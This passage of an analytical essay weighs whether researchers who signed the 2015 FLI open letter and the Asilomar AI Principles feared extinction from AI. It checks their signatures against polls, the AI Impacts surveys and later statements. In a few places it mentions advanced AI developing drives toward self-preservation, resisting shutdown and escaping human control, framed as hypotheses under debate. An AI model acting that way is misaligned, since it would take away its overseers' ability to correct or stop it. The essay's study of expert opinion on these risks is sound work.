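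Etzioni signed the 2015 letter but was far from fearing superintelligence. In March 2018, at a conference hosted by Jeff Bezos in Palm Springs, the roboticist Rodney Brooks debated the dangers of AI with the writer Sam Harris. Etzioni then criticised Harris, saying AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence. Metz reports Etzioni's view that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for starting to worry was "very much a fringe argument".

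Etzioni was right about his own views, and his signature is no evidence that he feared extinction. His account of his colleagues' views was less reliable, since Russell was clearly an AI scientist and was worried. Etzioni had made the same kind of claim about his colleagues in 2016, based on a small poll.

### The case that the field had changed its mind

According to *The AI Wars* (Conn 2015), written for FLI, few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly". Its evidence came from a December symposium at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. Legg argued there that if a transition as large as advanced AI might be coming, it was only responsible to prepare for its technical, social and legal sides. He called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized".

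LeCun and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, were unmoved. LeCun saw no reason for anyone to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine, though the priorities document attached to the letter he had signed explains how a machine might resist shutdown without one. Ng compared fears about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. He still said he was glad other people were studying the ethics of AI, but he did not want to spend his own time on it.

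Conn concluded that many researchers still weren't worried, but that most now agreed it was better to consider safety sooner rather than later. This is a real change since the AAAI panel of 2009. But Conn's account also makes it harder to use the letter as proof of fear, because most of the famous names signed in January 2015, when by that account few researchers were worried. Those signers either belonged to a small minority or signed without being worried, as LeCun and Etzioni plainly did.

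Researchers' own writings are better evidence of concern. In May 2015 Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, collected such statements to answer articles claiming that no real AI researcher feared superintelligence. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended his review to FLI's readers and quoted his criteria. He included only prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", a point at which machines rapidly surpass humans. Some had said only that the subject was important and deserved study.

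Alexander profiled ten living researchers, as well as Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. Russell had written that capable systems with badly specified values could cause problems, "perhaps even species-ending problems". Legg had written in his doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, had told the Puerto Rico conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes, and that such systems "will not be under our control".

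None of this depends on the wording of an open letter. Five of the ten, including Russell and Legg, are also on FLI's list of prominent signatories. The other five, including Sutton, are not, so the list omits some people who had spoken plainly about the subject. It also includes some who dismissed it. Russell reported that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. If so, public statements understated the worry, though readers have only his word for it.

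Alexander looked for researchers with strong views, so the list in his review can refute the claim that no serious researcher was concerned, but it cannot show how common concern was. Not all ten researchers on the list were afraid. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humans and welcomed them as our heirs.

Alexander found that the two camps differed little about what to do. Both sceptics and believers thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. He quoted LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Krakovna summed up the agreement as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". I think this is the most accurate short description of what the signatures meant in 2015. It explains how LeCun and Russell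 could sign the same letter in good faith, without quantifying how worried anyone was.

### Who was in the room

Blue and Hogan object to how FLI produced the principles. They see the Asilomar process as a way to set the agenda for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They argue that by inviting selected experts and concentrating on speculative dangers, FLI kept the public out, drew attention away from harms that existing systems were already causing, and strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation. They point out that well-known critics of AI such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender neither attended the conference nor signed the principles.

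The Future of Life Institute calls its conferences "invite-only", and its staff wrote the first draft of the principles. Hibbard had been a guest at the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. He wrote that he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued there for a strong principle on transparency.

The charge that the conference ignored present harms is weaker. Only one of the main sessions was about superintelligence, and others were on economics and on law, policy and ethics. Eighteen of the 23 principles fall outside the "Longer-term Issues" group, including one on automated decisions in court. Weld, who thought talk of superhuman AI was a distraction, had the same vote as Bostrom, and the 90% rule let a small minority block any version it disliked.

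But the 90% rule gave a say only to the people FLI had chosen to invite. It could stop the organisers from pushing through a principle their guests opposed, but it could not correct for a guest list that left out people who would have objected. Opening the text for signature afterwards did not fix this, because later readers could only sign all 23 principles or decline, and FLI counted only those who signed.

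## Surveys and later statements as a check on the signatures

Unlike an open letter, a survey has a known response rate and records the answers of people who disagree. Its organisers define the population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and can ask directly how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Surveys suffer from self-selection too, and its effect can be large. At a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a question about extinction adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

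### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter, was the first to use a survey to argue that experts were not worried. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows. The survey had one question, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces in its summary, *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it.

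Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, six (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The answers "more than 25 years" and "never" together made up 92.5% of the replies.

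The magazine then printed a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell, who had answered the poll himself. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him as seeing no threat, though he was one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI. Bostrom, too, thought that existing surveys gave too little weight to late dates, and his book did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have run the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

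Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on this point, since a researcher can expect a danger in 40 years and want to start work on it now. But the poll does help in comparing the Fellows with the Asilomar participants. A quarter of the Fellows who replied said that superintelligence would never arrive, which is hard to reconcile with Principle 19's advice against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. Ten months later, at least 90% of the Asilomar participants supported that principle. Some Fellows may have chosen "never" without meaning it literally, but the comparison suggests that the people at Asilomar were more open to the possibility of superintelligence than senior researchers in general.

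Dafoe and Russell cited a survey that Bostrom had run in 2012–13 with the philosopher Vincent Müller as evidence about danger. They wrote that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. However, only 29 of those 100 researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The 15% also combines catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups and received replies from 170 of the 549 people (31%). Two of the groups were people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI. Respondents across all four groups gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%, but the average among the most-cited researchers was 8%.

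In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the inference that superintelligence poses no danger because it is far off, and wrote of their remaining differences that "time will tell". Etzioni, Russell and Bostrom had all signed the 2015 letter less than two years earlier.

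### Three surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys that ask AI researchers about extinction. The first took place in 2016, between the release of the letter and the Asilomar conference, so it is the best available check on what the field thought at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more conferences and journals.

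| Year | Replies | Response rate | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

For the 5% figure, the organisers told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, and defined it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

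The last column of the table comes closest to the 2015 letter's call for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. About half of the researchers who got this question in 2016 wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had. The others may still have thought the research worthwhile, so this does not mean that half the field would have refused to sign.

In 2022 and 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction more directly. In the 2023 survey, each respondent received one of three questions at random. The median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%, both with no time limit and within the next hundred years. The median estimate of the probability that human inability to control AI would cause these outcomes was 10%.

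These answers are not quite consistent. Loss of control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route should be no more probable than extinction by AI in general. Respondents gave it a higher probability, perhaps because a question that names a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The 5% is therefore a rough indication at best. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

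Most respondents were optimistic despite the median of 5%. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Overall, 58% of respondents did so, or about 1,570 people. That is close to the 1,797 researchers on the Asilomar list, but the survey respondents each gave a probability.

Respondents' priorities did not closely match those probabilities. The organisers summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI system might follow its instructions exactly and still not give people what they wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In answer to another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely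 or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can evidently give extinction a 5% chance while considering public alarm ill-informed and working on something else. Many of the people who signed in 2015 may have thought much the same.

### Objections to the surveys

Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 letter as president of AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected particularly to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, because not every researcher accepts that it will. This is a fair criticism of the 5% in the table, which is conditional on that assumption. Someone who accepted the 5% but gave such machines a 50% chance of ever existing would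 put the overall risk at 2.5%. However, the more direct extinction questions did not depend on the assumption, and their medians were no lower.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the organisers had asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that surveys like this attract junior people with fewer emails to answer, and pointed out that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had taken money from funders who worry about existential risk.

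Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers many of these points in *FAQ*, a post on the group's blog. She explains that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that the organisers paid people to take part so that the uninterested would answer too. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. The most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The headline figure therefore cannot be explained by strongly worried researchers being more likely to take part.

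This is a good defence against one kind of bias, but Grace and colleagues cannot know what the other 85% would have said. A well-run survey also doesn't make its respondents good forecasters. Dietterich doubted that most of them were performing "a careful risk analysis", and Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. This matters less for judging the signatures, because the question there is what researchers believed, not whether they were right.

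### Surveys that asked about something else

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected that asking for probabilities hides how varied researchers' concerns are. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", without suggesting any particular danger.

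Only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. Adding the separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment raises the total to at most 12%. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the result as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. It is, but it is compatible with the 5% median, since a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. The 3% figure counts against the claim that the signatures show extinction to be the field's main worry, but it doesn't show much about how many researchers take the possibility seriously.

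Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about P(doom), slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and they tended to think the risks were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

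About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, and Weld held a similar position. He endorsed Principle 21 but feared that talk of superhuman AI was a distraction.

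Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the priorities document's point that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to avoid shutdown. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that better explanations might change their minds. But their lack of concern could equally explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find a subject implausible seldom read about it. His sample is small, and most of its safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he was affiliated with.

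Two surveys reported in 2026 point to greater alarm, though neither measures extinction risk. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, who thought that if nobody acts, 18 of 24 kinds of risk are each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Humanity could recover from the first two, and specialists in AI risk aren't a representative sample of AI researchers. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace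 and colleagues, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the two questions differ too much to measure by how much.

### What the same people signed later

Another check is to see what signatories of the early texts did when someone offered them stronger wording. Three later statements allow this.

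In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In support, it quoted Principle 20 of the Asilomar AI Principles, which it called "widely-endorsed", directly after a sentence about "profound risks to society and humanity". Principle 20 itself mentions only a profound change in the history of life, which could be for the better, and signing it in 2017 did not mean agreeing to a pause.

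In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a hundred million could hardly endorse that statement, though they could endorse Principle 21. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

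All six of the researchers below signed the 2015 letter.

| Signatory of the 2015 letter | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence prohibition, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun | No | No | No |
| Hassabis | No | Yes | No |
| Sutskever | No | Yes | No |

The extinction statement is the best evidence here that leading researchers came to take existential risk seriously, since five of the six signed it and its wording is clear. LeCun's refusals to sign are just as informative. He publicly disagreed with the premise of the pause letter. He and Yampolskiy had both signed the 2015 letter and the Asilomar Principles, yet according to Field, LeCun puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero and Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

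The other refusals are harder to interpret. Hinton still worked at Google in March 2023 and left that spring, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Hassabis and Sutskever led laboratories that a pause would have stopped. Both signed the statement on extinction two months later, so they can't have declined to sign the pause letter because they thought the risk was negligible. They may have thought a pause was unworkable, or disliked what it would do to their companies.

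Hassabis later moved closer to supporting a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, named Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. In September, according to Axios, he backed a call from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for a slowdown. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to agree to a slowdown might be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

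Hinton and Bengio both say their views changed after they signed the early documents, so their later positions don't show that they were already sounding the alarm in 2015. In April 2023 Bengio wrote on his blog that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and that he had changed his mind because progress had accelerated unexpectedly. He had signed the Asilomar Principles six years before. The following month Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His earlier estimate doesn't prove that he was unconcerned in 2015, since people can worry about a distant risk, as Dafoe and Russell had argued against Etzioni. But much of his alarm in 2023 rested on a belief about timing that he had not held when he signed.

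LeCun's later dismissal of existential risk also does not make his 2015 signature insincere, because at the time he said that people should think about precautions even against a very unlikely AI uprising. The wider field did not necessarily follow its most famous members. In surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and October 2023, after Hinton and Bengio had publicly changed their minds.

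Establishing what a signatory believed in 2015 or 2017 requires something that person wrote or said at about that time. Such evidence exists for Russell, who had written of "species-ending problems" by May 2015.
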